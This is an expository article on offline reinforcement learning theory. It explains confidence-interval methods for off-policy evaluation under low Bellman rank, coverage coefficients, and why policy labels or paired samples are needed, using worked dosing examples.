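The error in a target policy's predicted value equals the average Bellman error under that policy, divided by $1-\gamma$. A learner with a fixed dataset cannot measure this average because nobody ran the target policy, but it can measure the averages under the behaviour policies. Zanette and Wainwright keep every candidate value function that is consistent with these measurements. The range of values these candidates predict is a confidence interval for the target policy's true value. If the target policy's embedding is a combination of the behaviour policies' embeddings, small average Bellman errors under the behaviour policies limit the error under the target policy, and therefore the width of the interval.

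Suppose two clinics treat the same kind of patient. Clinic 1 always gives a low dose of a drug, clinic 2 always gives a high dose, and the target policy always gives the dose halfway between them. Suppose also that the dose doesn't affect a patient's condition at later visits, and that the true benefit and all the candidates' predictions are linear in the dose. Then a candidate's Bellman error at the medium dose is the average of its errors at the low and high doses, so its function embedding can be the list of its mean errors at those two doses. The policy embeddings are $(1,0)$ for clinic 1, $(0,1)$ for clinic 2 and $(0.5,0.5)$ for the target, even though the log contains no medium doses.

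### The confidence set

The method tests candidates with weighted averages of the Bellman error. A test function $w$ gives each record a weight between $-1$ and $1$, which can depend on the state, the action and an optional label, such as the name of the clinic. Let $e_f = f-\mathcal{T}^\pi f$ be the Bellman error of $f$ for the target policy $\pi$, and let $\mu$ be the distribution of the records. With unlimited data, the learner would keep the candidates that satisfy

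$$\mathbb{E}_\mu[\,w\,e_f\,]=0 \quad\text{for every test function } w \text{ in a chosen set } W.$$

The constant function $w=1$ tests the average error over the whole dataset. A function that is 1 on clinic 1's records and 0 elsewhere tests that clinic separately. Testing every state-action pair separately would enforce the full Bellman equation on the logged pairs, but when the state space is large, there are far too few records to do this. Numerical analysts make a similar compromise when they solve differential equations in "weak" form, where the equation only has to hold after averaging against a set of test functions.

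The learner estimates each weighted average from single transitions:

$$\hat{\mathcal{E}}_w(f)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\big(f(s_i,a_i)-r_i-\gamma f(s'_i,\pi(s'_i))\big).$$

There is no square in this formula, so the double-sampling problem doesn't arise. But even the true value function rarely gives exactly zero in a finite sample. The confidence set therefore allows a margin:

$$\hat C_\pi=\left\{f\in F:\ \frac{|\hat{\mathcal{E}}_w(f)|}{\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_i w_i^2+\lambda}}\le\sqrt{\frac{\rho}{n}}\ \text{ for every } w\in W\right\}.$$

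The number $\rho$ sets how strict the tests are. Dividing by the size of $w$ adjusts each test to the amount of data behind it. If a clinic supplied a share $p$ of the records, its test allows a mean error of about $\sqrt{\rho/(pn)}$, where $pn$ is the number of records from that clinic. The small constant $\lambda$, of order $\rho/n$, limits the influence of test functions that are close to zero on almost all of the data, because these tests are noisy and provide little information.

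The last step is to compute $J_f(\pi)$, the value that $f$ predicts for the target at the start, for every candidate in the set. The interval runs from the lowest of these predictions to the highest:

$$\underline J(\pi)=\min_{f\in\hat C_\pi}J_f(\pi),\qquad \overline J(\pi)=\max_{f\in\hat C_\pi}J_f(\pi).$$

Suppose the log has 9 million records from clinic 1 and 1 million from clinic 2, with $\rho=20$ and $\gamma=0.9$. The tests then allow mean errors of about 0.0015 at clinic 1 and 0.0045 at clinic 2. The next table applies them to four candidates, ignoring sampling noise, when the target's true value is 0.6:

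| Candidate | Mean error at clinic 1 | Mean error at clinic 2 | Result | Predicted value of the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True function | 0 | 0 | kept | 0.600 |
| $f_1$ | 0.001 | 0.004 | kept | 0.625 |
| $f_2$ | −0.001 | −0.002 | kept | 0.585 |
| $f_3$ | 0 | 0.006 | eliminated | 0.630 |

For $f_1$, the mean error at the medium dose is 0.0025, and dividing by $1-\gamma$ gives an overestimate of 0.025. The interval runs from 0.585 to 0.625. The learner doesn't have to identify which of the three remaining candidates is right, and it never uses the embeddings.

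### When the interval contains the true value

The interval is only trustworthy if a suitable function is in the class to begin with. Zanette and Wainwright assume weak realizability, which means that $F$ contains a function $f^\circ$ with

$$\mathbb{E}_\mu[\,w\,e_{f^\circ}]=0\ \text{ for every } w\in W \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}_{d^\pi}[\,e_{f^\circ}]=0.$$

The first condition keeps $f^\circ$ in the confidence set, up to sampling error. The second makes the value predicted by $f^\circ$ exactly $J(\pi)$, by the telescoping identity. Adding test functions shrinks the confidence set but makes weak realizability harder to satisfy, unless the value-function class contains $Q^\pi$, which meets both conditions for any $W$.

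Their first theorem covers independent records, a finite set $\Pi$ of target policies, a finite set $W$ and a class of $N$ candidates. It uses the settings

$$\rho = c\,\log\frac{|W|\,|\Pi|\,N}{\delta},\qquad \lambda=c'\,\frac{\rho}{n},$$

where $c$ and $c'$ are constants. If weak realizability holds for every policy in $\Pi$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ all of their intervals contain the true values, and both ends of each interval are within

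$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\max_{f\in C_\pi}\big|\mathbb{E}_{d^\pi}[e_f]\big|$$

of $J(\pi)$. Here $C_\pi$ is the set of candidates that meet the constraints when exact averages under $\mu$ replace the sample averages. Strictly speaking its margins are twice as large, but Zanette and Wainwright absorb this factor into $\rho$, and so do the calculations below.

The statistical part of the proof shows that, with high probability, $\hat C_\pi$ contains every function that passes all tests exactly and is itself contained in $C_\pi$. The confidence set $\hat C_\pi$ therefore contains $f^\circ$, so $J(\pi)$ lies between the lowest and highest predictions. The short deterministic part then applies the telescoping identity to the functions in $C_\pi$ to bound how far these two predictions can be from $J(\pi)$.

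With a million candidates, two test functions, one target policy and $\delta=0.05$, the logarithm in $\rho$ is about 17.5, so $\rho=20$ is reasonable if we ignore the constant $c$. A more general theorem covers infinite classes. If the policies, candidates and test functions each have about $k$ parameters, $\rho$ grows roughly like $k\log n$. For richer classes, such as smooth functions without a fixed number of parameters, $\rho$ grows like a power of $n$, and the interval shrinks more slowly than $1/\sqrt n$. The general theorem also allows the distribution of each record to depend on earlier records, as when a clinic changes its protocol as results come in.

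### The off-policy cost coefficient

So far the width depends on the largest average Bellman error under the target policy that the tests leave possible. The off-policy cost coefficient compares the square of this error with what the method would allow if the target policy itself had produced the data:

$$\kappa_\pi=\max_{f\in C_\pi}\frac{\big(\mathbb{E}_{d^\pi}[e_f]\big)^2}{(1+\lambda)\,\rho/n}.$$

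Substituting this into the theorem gives

$$\overline J(\pi)-\underline J(\pi)\ \le\ \frac{2\sqrt{1+\lambda}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\kappa_\pi\,\frac{\rho}{n}}.$$

If the data come from the target policy and $W$ contains the constant function, $\kappa_\pi$ is at most 1. With $\gamma=0.9$, $\rho=20$ and 10 million records, the width is then at most 0.028. For comparison, Zanette and Wainwright assume that true values lie between $-1$ and $1$. If $\kappa_\pi$ is 4, the bound on the width doubles, and reducing it to 0.028 again takes four times as much data.

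For data from other policies, the constant test function alone gives their Lemma 4:

$$\kappa_\pi\ \le\ \max_{f\in C_\pi}\frac{\big(\mathbb{E}_{d^\pi}[e_f]\big)^2}{\big(\mathbb{E}_{\mu}[e_f]\big)^2}.$$

The bound holds because the constant test keeps $(\mathbb{E}_\mu[e_f])^2$, the denominator of $\kappa_\pi$, below $(1+\lambda)\rho/n$. It is useless if errors cancel in the log but not under the target policy. Suppose the only clinic in the log chooses between the low and the high dose by a coin flip, and the target policy always gives the high dose. A candidate that is 0.02 too low at the low dose and 0.02 too high at the high dose has an average error of zero in the log and 0.02 under the target policy. Its predicted value is 0.2 too high, and the constant test would not detect the error even with more records.

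Yet the density ratio in this example is never more than 2, and the Bellman rank is at most 2. Neither property is enough by itself for reliable evaluation. Jiang and Xie cite a 2021 proof by Foster and co-authors that no method can reliably evaluate a policy from a reasonable amount of data given only realizability and bounded density ratios. Liu and colleagues find that low Bellman rank is also not enough under the standard assumptions about data and coverage.

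### Testing each behaviour policy separately

Cancellation between behaviour policies is easier to prevent if the log records which policy produced each transition. Suppose there are $m$ behaviour policies, and policy $j$ supplies a share $p_j$ of the records, each drawn from that policy's discounted state-action distribution. (A log of long episodes can be converted to this form by drawing one step from each episode, taking step $t$ with probability $(1-\gamma)\gamma^t$.) The natural test functions are the label indicators $w_j$, which equal 1 on the records of policy $j$ and 0 on all others.

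Let $\mathbb{E}_j[e_f]$ be the average Bellman error of $f$ under behaviour policy $j$, still with the target's Bellman update. Only a share $p_j$ of the records counts in test $j$, so $\mathbb{E}_\mu[w_j e_f]=p_j\,\mathbb{E}_j[e_f]$ and $\mathbb{E}_\mu[w_j^2]=p_j$. For every $f$ in $C_\pi$, the constraint for $w_j$ is therefore

$$p_j^2\,\big(\mathbb{E}_j[e_f]\big)^2\ \le\ \frac{\rho}{n}\,(p_j+\lambda).$$

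The shares add up to 1, so summing over all $m$ policies gives

$$\sum_{j=1}^m p_j^2\big(\mathbb{E}_j[e_f]\big)^2\ \le\ \frac{\rho}{n}\,(1+m\lambda).$$

Dividing the squared error under the target by this sum leads to Lemma 5:

$$\kappa_\pi\ \le\ \frac{1+m\lambda}{1+\lambda}\;\max_{f\in C_\pi}\frac{\big(\mathbb{E}_{d^\pi}[e_f]\big)^2}{\sum_j p_j^2\big(\mathbb{E}_j[e_f]\big)^2}.$$

The first factor is close to 1 unless the number of policies is comparable to $n/\rho$. With 10 million records and $\rho=20$, the factor would differ noticeably from 1 only if there were hundreds of thousands of policies with about 20 records each.

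The ratio in Lemma 5 still depends on which functions are in the class, and Bellman rank removes this dependence. Replace every average error by the inner product of a policy embedding and the function embedding $\xi_f$, and collect the behaviour policies' embeddings in the matrix

$$\Sigma_\nu=\sum_{j=1}^m p_j^2\,\nu_j\nu_j^\top.$$

The ratio becomes

$$\frac{\langle\nu_\pi,\xi_f\rangle^2}{\sum_j p_j^2\langle\nu_j,\xi_f\rangle^2}=\frac{\langle\nu_\pi,\xi_f\rangle^2}{\xi_f^\top\Sigma_\nu\,\xi_f}\ \le\ \nu_\pi^\top\Sigma_\nu^{-1}\nu_\pi,$$

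where the last step is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The result is Lemma 6:

$$\kappa_\pi\ \le\ \frac{1+m\lambda}{1+\lambda}\;\|\nu_\pi\|^2_{\Sigma_\nu^{-1}}.$$

### Which directions the data must cover

The function embeddings that can pass the tests lie inside an ellipsoid, $\xi^\top\Sigma_\nu\,\xi\le(1+m\lambda)\rho/n$, which is narrow in directions with many records and long in directions with few. A candidate's error under the target is the inner product of its embedding with $\nu_\pi$, so it can be large only if $\nu_\pi$ has a substantial component along one of the long axes.

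The squared norm in Lemma 6 also has a more concrete form. Suppose that the target's embedding is a weighted sum of the behaviour policies' embeddings, $\nu_\pi=\sum_j c_j\nu_j$. Then the squared norm equals

$$\sum_{j=1}^m\Big(\frac{c_j}{p_j}\Big)^2,$$

with the weights chosen to make this sum as small as possible if there is more than one way to write $\nu_\pi$. A target is expensive to evaluate if it relies heavily on a policy with few records. For the medium dose, both weights are 0.5, so equal shares give a bound of 2. The density ratio for this target is infinite, because nobody received the medium dose, but its embedding lies between two directions that the log covers well.

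Extrapolating beyond the logged doses gives a wider interval. Consider a target dose as far above the high dose as the high dose is above the low one. Its embedding is $(-1,2)$, because extending a straight line that far past its second point adds the difference between the two points once more. With equal shares, the bound is 20, and the interval is about three times as wide as for the medium dose.

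All of this assumes that errors are linear in the dose. If the true benefit and the candidates can curve, we need a third number, the difference between a candidate's error at the medium dose and the average of its errors at the other two doses. Both clinics' embeddings have a zero in this coordinate and the target's does not, so the behaviour policies' embeddings no longer determine the target's, and Lemma 6 gives no bound. We cannot tell from the log whether the errors are linear, because it has no records of the medium dose.

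The rank $d$ limits how many policies the data must come from, although it does not appear in the bound. In the earlier example of 200 clinics with rank 5, data from five clinics with linearly independent embeddings are enough for a finite bound. The bound may still be large if those embeddings are nearly parallel or if one of the five clinics has few records.

Jiang and Xie describe a bound of the same form for linear candidates under Bellman completeness. It replaces $\nu_\pi$ with the target's mean feature vector and builds the matrix from the features of individual records. The two matrices differ for the single clinic that flips a coin. Its records contain both doses, so the feature matrix covers both directions, but $\Sigma_\nu$ covers only one because the clinic's average embedding is $(0.5,0.5)$.

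### Unequal shares and missing directions

The next table shows how the split of 10 million records between the two clinics affects the evaluation of the medium dose, again with $\gamma=0.9$ and $\rho=20$ and ignoring constants. The last two columns come from applying the two label constraints separately, without the summation and the Cauchy–Schwarz step in the lemmas' proofs.

| Shares of clinics 1 and 2 | Bound from Lemma 6 | Interval width | Bound from the separate constraints | Interval width |
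|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 25.3 | 0.14 | 4.4 | 0.06 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 2 | 0.04 | 2 | 0.04 |
| 1 and 0 | none | no guarantee | none | no guarantee |

For the first row, $\Sigma_\nu$ is diagonal with entries $0.81$ and $0.01$, so the squared norm is

$$\frac{0.5^2}{0.81}+\frac{0.5^2}{0.01}\approx 25.3.$$

Almost all of this comes from the high-dose clinic, which has only a tenth of the records.

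The bound in Lemma 6 is looser than necessary. Taken separately, the constraints allow mean errors of about 0.0015 at clinic 1 and 0.0045 at clinic 2. The error at the medium dose is then at most 0.003, which gives a width of 0.06. The lemma limits only the sum of the squared errors, weighted by $p_j^2$. If all the error were at clinic 2, it could reach 0.014 under the lemma, which is more than the constraint for clinic 2 allows. For a hospital with shares of 0.9 and 0.1, the lemma requires about 127 million records to reduce the width to 0.04, but the separate constraints show that 22 million are enough.

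In the last row, only the low-dose clinic is in the log. A candidate that is correct at the low dose and 0.02 too high at the high dose passes every test. Its error at the medium dose is 0.01, so it overestimates the target's value by 0.1, however many records the log has. The coefficient $\kappa_\pi$ grows in proportion to $n$, which cancels the benefit of more data.

In this case $\Sigma_\nu$ has no inverse. Zanette and Wainwright assume that the inverse exists and note that a regularised version of the result covers other cases. Regularisation can handle targets that don't require information about the missing direction, though it cannot supply that information. For example, a target that always gives the low dose has the embedding $(1,0)$, and the data from clinic 1 are enough to evaluate it.

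### The cost of splitting the data

Labels also have a cost. Suppose that $m$ branches of a hospital follow the same protocol, each supplies a share $1/m$ of the records, and the target policy is that same protocol. If all branches have one label, the coefficient is at most 1. If each branch has its own label and the label indicators are the only test functions, every weight $c_j$ and every share $p_j$ is $1/m$, so Lemma 6 gives

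$$\sum_{j=1}^m\Big(\frac{1/m}{1/m}\Big)^2=m.$$

With 100 branches, the bound on the width grows tenfold, from 0.028 to 0.28, although the records are the same. The width itself grows, not just the bound, because each test has only a hundredth of the data and so has to allow a mean error ten times as large. A candidate that is wrong by the same amount at every branch can pass all 100 tests, even though an average over all the records would reveal the error.

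Adding the constant test function, which pools the data, fixes this. Zanette and Wainwright prove in their Lemma 3 that combining several sets of test functions gives a coefficient no larger than the smallest of their separate coefficients, so the coefficient is again at most 1. The addition makes $\rho$ slightly larger, because its logarithmic term now depends on 101 test functions instead of 100.

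Pooling helps in the two-clinic example too. With equal shares, the average of the log has the embedding $(0.5,0.5)$, the same as the target's, so adding the constant function lowers the coefficient from 2 to 1 and the width from 0.04 to 0.028. With shares of 0.9 and 0.1, the average of the log is far from the target, and the coefficient only falls from about 4.4 to 3.8. A learner that knew the weights $c_j$ could lower this coefficient to about 2.8 by using a test function proportional to $c_j/p_j$ on the records of clinic $j$.

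### Choosing the policy with the highest lower bound

The same intervals can help a learner choose a policy. Zanette and Wainwright's max-min rule selects the policy $\tilde\pi$ in $\Pi$ with the highest lower end $\underline J(\pi)$. If weak realizability holds for every policy in $\Pi$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

$$J(\tilde\pi)\ \ge\ \max_{\pi\in\Pi}\left\{J(\pi)-\frac{\sqrt{1+\lambda}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\kappa_\pi\,\frac{\rho}{n}}\right\}.$$

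This is an oracle inequality, because it compares the learner with an imaginary oracle that knows the true value of every policy and how uncertain the evaluation of each one is. For any comparison policy $\pi$, the proof takes one line:

$$J(\tilde\pi)\ \ge\ \underline J(\tilde\pi)\ \ge\ \underline J(\pi)\ \ge\ J(\pi)-\frac{\sqrt{1+\lambda}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\kappa_\pi\,\frac{\rho}{n}}.$$

The first step holds because the interval for $\tilde\pi$ contains its true value, the second because $\tilde\pi$ has the highest lower end, and the third because of the width bound for $\pi$.

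Suppose one policy has an estimated value of 0.80 with an uncertainty of 0.30, and another has an estimated value of 0.70 with an uncertainty of 0.04. The rule is certain to find a policy worth at least 0.66, and the weak evidence about the first policy does not reduce this number. By contrast, as Jiang and Xie explain for a bandit with several arms, a learner that picks the highest point estimate can lose as much as the largest estimation error among all the arms. This can happen because an arm with very few records may look best by luck.

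Going from one policy to a thousand adds only about 7 to the logarithm in $\rho$, so a large set of policies requires little extra data. But the assumption becomes much stronger, because the class has to contain a suitable function for each of the thousand policies. If it lacks one for a bad policy, the lower end for that policy may be too high, and the rule may choose that policy.

### What the learner cannot compute or check

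Lemma 6 assumes that embeddings exist, but the learner doesn't know them, so it cannot calculate $\kappa_\pi$. It can still compute the interval and its width directly from the data. Jiang and Xie point out that a simpler form of pessimism, which subtracts an error bound from each point estimate, would require the coverage coefficient, which the learner generally doesn't know. The confidence-set method doesn't require it. But a hospital cannot use Lemma 6 to work out in advance how many records it needs unless it already knows how its own protocols relate to the one it wants to evaluate.

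A narrow interval can also be wrong. Weak realizability requires a function whose average error under the target policy is zero, and the log may contain no data on the target policy to check this. If all the candidates fail the tests, either the assumption is false or $\rho$ is too small. If some pass, there may still be no suitable one among them. For example, if the only candidate left is exactly right at both clinics but wrong at the medium dose, the interval has zero width and misses the true value. The theorem leaves the constants $c$ and $c'$ unspecified, so a user has to choose $\rho$ without knowing exactly which value gives 95% confidence.

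The difficulty of computing the interval depends on the candidates. If they are linear in known features, each test function adds two linear constraints, and finding the two ends means solving a standard convex optimisation problem. With 100 label indicators and a limit on the size of the coefficients, there are 201 constraints. For neural networks, finding the lowest prediction is a minimax problem, in which one part of the program adjusts the candidate while another looks for the test it fails. Jiang and Xie report some successes with related methods, but note that these methods can be difficult to tune.

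The guarantee covers only the target's average value from the start, so a function in the confidence set may be wrong about most individual patients. Methods that control the squared Bellman error give more information about the function itself, but they usually need Bellman completeness. Zanette (2022), in *When is Realizability Sufficient for Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, relaxes that requirement by treating violations of completeness as a factor that increases the amount of data needed.

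## What the dataset must contain: policy labels, paired samples and coverage

Zanette and Wainwright's separate tests need a log that labels each record with the behaviour policy that generated it. Liu and colleagues study a harder task, in which the candidates approximate the optimal value function $Q^\star$ and the target is the optimal policy $\pi^\star$, which the learner doesn't know. Their log may come from any number of policies and needs no policy labels, but the records must come in pairs, with both records in a pair generated by the same policy.

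### Why pairs prevent cancellation

Liu and colleagues assume a low Q-type rank over all policies, so that for every policy $\pi$ and every candidate $f$

$$\mathcal{E}(f,\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d^{\pi}}\big[(f-\mathcal{T}f)(s,a)\big]=\langle\nu(\pi),\xi(f)\rangle.$$

Here $d^\pi$ averages over the $H$ steps of an episode, so there is one matrix instead of $H$. (Liu and colleagues sum over the steps instead, which multiplies every error by $H$.) The proof uses the condition only for $\pi^\star$ and the policies that generated the logged data, but we don't know $\pi^\star$ in advance.

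Suppose two doctors follow different policies and each supply half of a hospital's records. A candidate's average Bellman error is $+0.3$ under the first doctor's policy and $-0.3$ under the second's, so its average over the whole log is zero. The candidate therefore passes a test of the overall average, however many records there are. If the first doctor's policy is optimal, the candidate's average error under the target policy is still 0.3.

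Now take two independent records and multiply their errors. The mean of the product is the product of the two means:

| Source of the two records | Mean of the product |
|---|---|
| Both from doctor 1 | $0.3\times 0.3=0.09$ |
| Both from doctor 2 | $(-0.3)\times(-0.3)=0.09$ |
| One from each | $0.3\times(-0.3)=-0.09$ |

If both records always come from the same doctor, the product averages 0.09, which shows that the candidate is wrong. If the learner draws the two records independently from the pooled log, half of the pairs come from different doctors, and the average is zero again.

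The two records only have to share a policy, so they can come from two different patients. Baird's remedy for the double-sampling problem requires them to share a state and action. The test here is weaker, because the product measures the square of a policy's average error, and errors in different states under the same policy can still cancel in that average.

Liu and colleagues call their assumption about the data double policy sampling. For each data point, a policy is drawn at random from some distribution over policies and then generates two independent transitions. The data point contains both transitions but not which policy generated them.

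### From paired errors to a guarantee

Let $\hat e_i(f)$ be the error $f(s,a)-r-\max_{a'}f(s',a')$ on the first transition of pair $i$, and $\hat e_i'(f)$ the same error on the second. With $n$ pairs, the learner computes a score for each of the $N$ candidates and keeps those whose score is below a threshold:

$$\hat L(f)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\hat e_i(f)\,\hat e_i'(f)\ \le\ \epsilon_n,\qquad \epsilon_n=H^2\sqrt{\frac{\log(2N/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

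The factor $H^2$ appears because rewards in this paper can be as high as 1 per step, so predictions lie between 0 and $H$.

The guarantee also needs a measure of coverage. Let $\Sigma$ be the average of $\nu(\pi)\nu(\pi)^\top$ over the policies behind the log, each weighted by how often it comes up. Policy feature coverage is the number

$$C_\nu=\nu(\pi^\star)^\top\,\Sigma^{\dagger}\,\nu(\pi^\star),$$

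where $\Sigma^\dagger$ is the pseudo-inverse, a version of the inverse that exists for every matrix. Lemma 8 in the paper states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, $Q^\star$ stays in the confidence set and every function $f$ in the set satisfies

$$\mathcal{E}(f,\pi^\star)^2\ \le\ 2\,C_\nu\,\epsilon_n,$$

up to a constant factor. The proof starts with the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, as in Zanette and Wainwright's Lemma 6:

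$$\mathcal{E}(f,\pi^\star)^2=\langle\nu(\pi^\star),\xi(f)\rangle^2\ \le\ C_\nu\;\xi(f)^\top\Sigma\,\xi(f)=C_\nu\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\mathcal{E}(f,\pi)^2\big].$$

The last expectation is over the policies that generated the log, and it equals the mean of the score $\hat L(f)$. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far sample averages differ from their means, all $N$ scores are probably within about $\epsilon_n$ of their means. The mean score of $Q^\star$ is zero, so the learner keeps it. Any other function the learner keeps has a mean score of at most $2\epsilon_n$.

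The lemma concerns only the average error under $\pi^\star$. How much a small error there helps the learner choose a policy depends on a separate quantity, the decision complexity.

### What the coverage coefficient measures

Suppose that behaviour policy $j$ comes up with probability $p_j$ and that the target's embedding is a weighted sum of the behaviour policies' embeddings, with weights $c_j$. Then

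$$C_\nu=\sum_j \frac{c_j^2}{p_j},$$

with the weights chosen to make the sum as small as possible. The corresponding number for labelled data in Lemma 6 was the sum of $(c_j/p_j)^2$, which is never smaller. The next table compares the two for earlier examples:

| Log and target | Policy feature coverage | Lemma 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Two clinics, shares 0.5 and 0.5, target halfway between them | 1 | 2 |
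| The same, with shares 0.9 and 0.1 | 2.8 | 25.3 |
| 100 branches with the same protocol as the target | 1 | 100 |

In the last row, the paired score combines evidence from all the branches, whereas separate label tests do not. A candidate that is wrong by 0.1 at every branch has a mean paired score of 0.01, regardless of the number of branches.

The coefficient must count as infinite whenever the target's embedding is not a combination of the behaviour policies' embeddings, because the pseudo-inverse in the definition can otherwise give a misleadingly small value. Suppose the log comes entirely from a policy with the embedding $(1,0)$ and the target's embedding is $(0.5,0.5)$. The formula gives $C_\nu=0.25$, which makes this log look better than data from the target policy itself. But the log does not limit a candidate's error in the second direction, so the Cauchy–Schwarz step fails.

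*The Role of Inherent Bellman Error in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Golowich and Moitra, 2024) uses the features of individual records to measure coverage, as does the bound for linear candidates that Jiang and Xie describe. But policy feature coverage uses only each policy's average features, so a log from one policy covers only one direction in feature space, no matter how varied the logged actions are.

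### A slower rate

The threshold $\epsilon_n$ limits the squared error and shrinks like $n^{-1/2}$, so the average error shrinks only like $n^{-1/4}$. Reducing it tenfold takes 10,000 times as many pairs. For a fixed number of labelled policies, Zanette and Wainwright's intervals shrink like $n^{-1/2}$, so narrowing them tenfold takes 100 times as much data.

The bound is weak at realistic sample sizes. With a million candidates, ten steps, $\delta=0.05$, perfect coverage ($C_\nu=1$) and 10 million pairs, it guarantees only that the mean error per step is below about 0.43. This adds up to 4.3 over the episode, compared with a largest possible total reward of 10. Guaranteeing a total error of 0.1 would take about 35 trillion pairs.

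The rates differ because labels let the learner average a policy's errors before squaring, which removes most of the noise, while anonymous pairs force it to multiply two noisy errors before averaging. If individual errors have a typical size of $\sigma$, each product has noise of about $\sigma^2$, even when the policy's average error is zero. Averaging $n$ products reduces this noise to $\sigma^2/\sqrt n$. The learner can't detect a squared average error smaller than that, so the smallest average error it can detect is about $\sigma/n^{1/4}$.

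How many records each policy supplies makes the difference. Suppose a log has $n$ labelled records from $m$ policies, with equal shares, and the learner multiplies every possible pair of records within each policy. For one policy, the noise in the average product is about $\sqrt2\,\sigma^2 m/n$. Averaging over $m$ policies divides it by $\sqrt m$, and taking the square root gives a smallest visible average error of about

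$$\sigma\,\frac{(2m)^{1/4}}{\sqrt n}.$$

If $m$ stays fixed as the log grows, this is the $n^{-1/2}$ rate. If every policy supplies only two records, $m$ is $n/2$, and the rate is $n^{-1/4}$. For 10 million records and $\sigma=0.5$, ignoring the number of candidates:

| Number of policies | Records per policy | Smallest visible average error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5,000,000 | 0.0002 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 0.001 |
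| 5,000,000 | 2 | 0.01 |

Testing each label separately would not work in the last row, because an average of two records has noise of about 0.35. Pairs still work there because the score combines millions of policies. So a learner with many records from each of a few policies should use the labels, while pairs are most useful when the log comes from a huge number of policies with very few records each. Liu and colleagues do not prove that $n^{-1/4}$ is the best possible rate for such data.

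### A process that defeats standard data

Both new requirements are unusual, and Liu and colleagues prove that neither can be replaced by its standard form. Standard data, in their paper, consists of independent single transitions $(s,a,r,s')$ whose states and actions come from one unknown distribution $\mu$. The transitions are neither labeled with the policy that produced them nor grouped by policy. Standard coverage is the largest density ratio between the optimal policy and $\mu$.

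Their proofs build on *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Jia, Rakhlin and colleagues, 2024), which studies how to evaluate a given policy. Foster and co-authors used rather artificial data in their 2021 proof that realizability and bounded density ratios are not enough, such as records from only the first two steps of an episode. Jia and colleagues proved that evaluation remains infeasible even when the log comes from an ordinary behaviour policy that runs through all the steps.

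Their process has two actions. The target policy always takes action 1, while the behaviour policy takes it with probability $1/H^2$ at each step and otherwise takes action 2. Density ratios are at most of order $H^3$. The class contains just two candidates, one of them correct, but telling them apart takes on the order of $2^H$ transitions.

The difficulty comes from large groups of states to which the candidates assign identical values. Two states in such a group may lead to different places, but the learner cannot use the candidates to tell them apart. It cannot rely on repeated observations either, because there are so many states that almost all of them appear in the log at most once. The best it can do is treat the group as one state and estimate where it leads on average. Jia and colleagues show that density ratios in this averaged process, rather than the real one, determine how much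 data evaluation needs in the worst case. In their example, the ratio in the averaged process grows exponentially with $H$.

Liu and colleagues turn this evaluation problem into a choice between policies with two changes:

1. They subtract 10 from the reward for action 2 in every state, which makes always taking action 1 optimal.
2. They add a first decision. Action $p$ leads into the process, and action $q$ pays a fixed amount halfway between the two candidates' predictions for it.

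The two predictions differ by $1/15$, so $p$ is either better or worse than $q$ by $1/30$. To come within $1/60$ of the optimum, the learner has to find out which candidate is right, and this again takes on the order of $2^H$ transitions.

The Bellman rank of this problem is tiny. One of the two candidates is the true function, so its column in the matrix is zero and the rank is at most 1. (Liu and colleagues use a more general argument, which represents $Q^\star$ and the optimal state values as linear functions of known features and gives a bound of 4.)

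#### Pairs without policy feature coverage

Lemma 21 still assumes paired data but replaces policy feature coverage with the standard density ratio. All records come from the single randomised behaviour policy, so any two of them form a valid pair. The density ratio is still of order $H^3$. No learner can have a data requirement that grows only polynomially with the rank, the horizon, the density ratio, $1/\varepsilon$ and $\log N$, because it would solve this problem with fewer samples than the exponential lower bound allows.

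Paired samples do not help here because there is only one policy embedding to learn from. The product of a pair's two errors measures the squared average error under the behaviour policy. The wrong candidate's average error can be close to zero under that policy but not under the target policy. Lemma 8 still holds, but $C_\nu$ must be infinite or grow exponentially with the horizon.

#### Policy feature coverage without pairs

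For Lemma 22, Liu and colleagues treat the same logged transitions as if they came from a random mixture of deterministic policies. Before each episode, the data collector draws a complete list of actions. The first is $p$ or $q$ with equal probability, and each later one is action 1 with probability $1/H^2$ and action 2 otherwise. Each list is a deterministic policy that ignores the state. A single transition collected this way has exactly the same distribution as one from the randomised policy, so the learner still needs on the order of $2^H$ transitions.

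But coverage is now good, because a fraction $1/(2H^4)$ of the lists begin with $p$, 1, 1, as the optimal policy does. After such a beginning, the policy's later actions don't affect the states from the third step onwards. The penalty for action 2 doesn't change the Bellman errors either, because it lowers the reward and the candidates' predictions equally. Liu and colleagues therefore treat the embeddings of these lists as equal to the target's, which gives $C_\nu\le 2H^4$. With $H=40$, that bound is about 5 million, while $2^{40}$ is about 1.1 trillion.

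If each list supplied two independent transitions, Lemma 8 would apply and a polynomial number of pairs would be enough. The lists that start like the optimal policy are rare, but the square of the wrong candidate's error on them is positive, and errors on other lists cannot cancel it. Labels would also work, because a learner that could see which list produced each record could keep the records whose lists begin with $p$, 1, 1 and average their errors directly. So the lemma rules out learning from single transitions when they are unlabeled.

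Together, the two proofs show that the same set of transitions can have good or useless policy feature coverage, depending on whether the randomization happened at each step or once per episode. The two cases cannot be told apart from individual transitions without policy labels.

### How new the result is

Liu and colleagues describe their result as the first characterization of offline learnability for general processes with low Bellman rank, and elsewhere add "without Bellman completeness". They do not cite Zanette and Wainwright. In 2022, Zanette and Wainwright had already proved a guarantee for logged data under a Bellman rank condition, also without completeness. Their guarantee also covers choosing a policy, through the max-min rule. The claim to be first is therefore too broad if it means any offline result based on low Bellman rank.

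The claim is more defensible in a narrower sense. The 2022 result needs a suitable function for every policy the learner might consider, while the new one needs only $Q^\star$. Zanette and Wainwright also assume a finite number of labelled behaviour policies and do not ask whether a learner could do without the labels, so Lemmas 21 and 22 are new in this respect. "Characterization" is still a strong word for a sufficient condition and two impossibility results, since other kinds of data may also be enough, as labels are in the example above.

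### Which logs have labels or pairs

Both papers are theoretical and do not examine how often real logs meet these conditions. Logs from randomised experiments come closest. An online shop that compares several versions of its recommendation system normally records which version each customer saw, and a clinical trial records each patient's treatment group. Such logs have policy labels and plenty of independent pairs, but they usually cover only a few policies, and therefore only a few directions.

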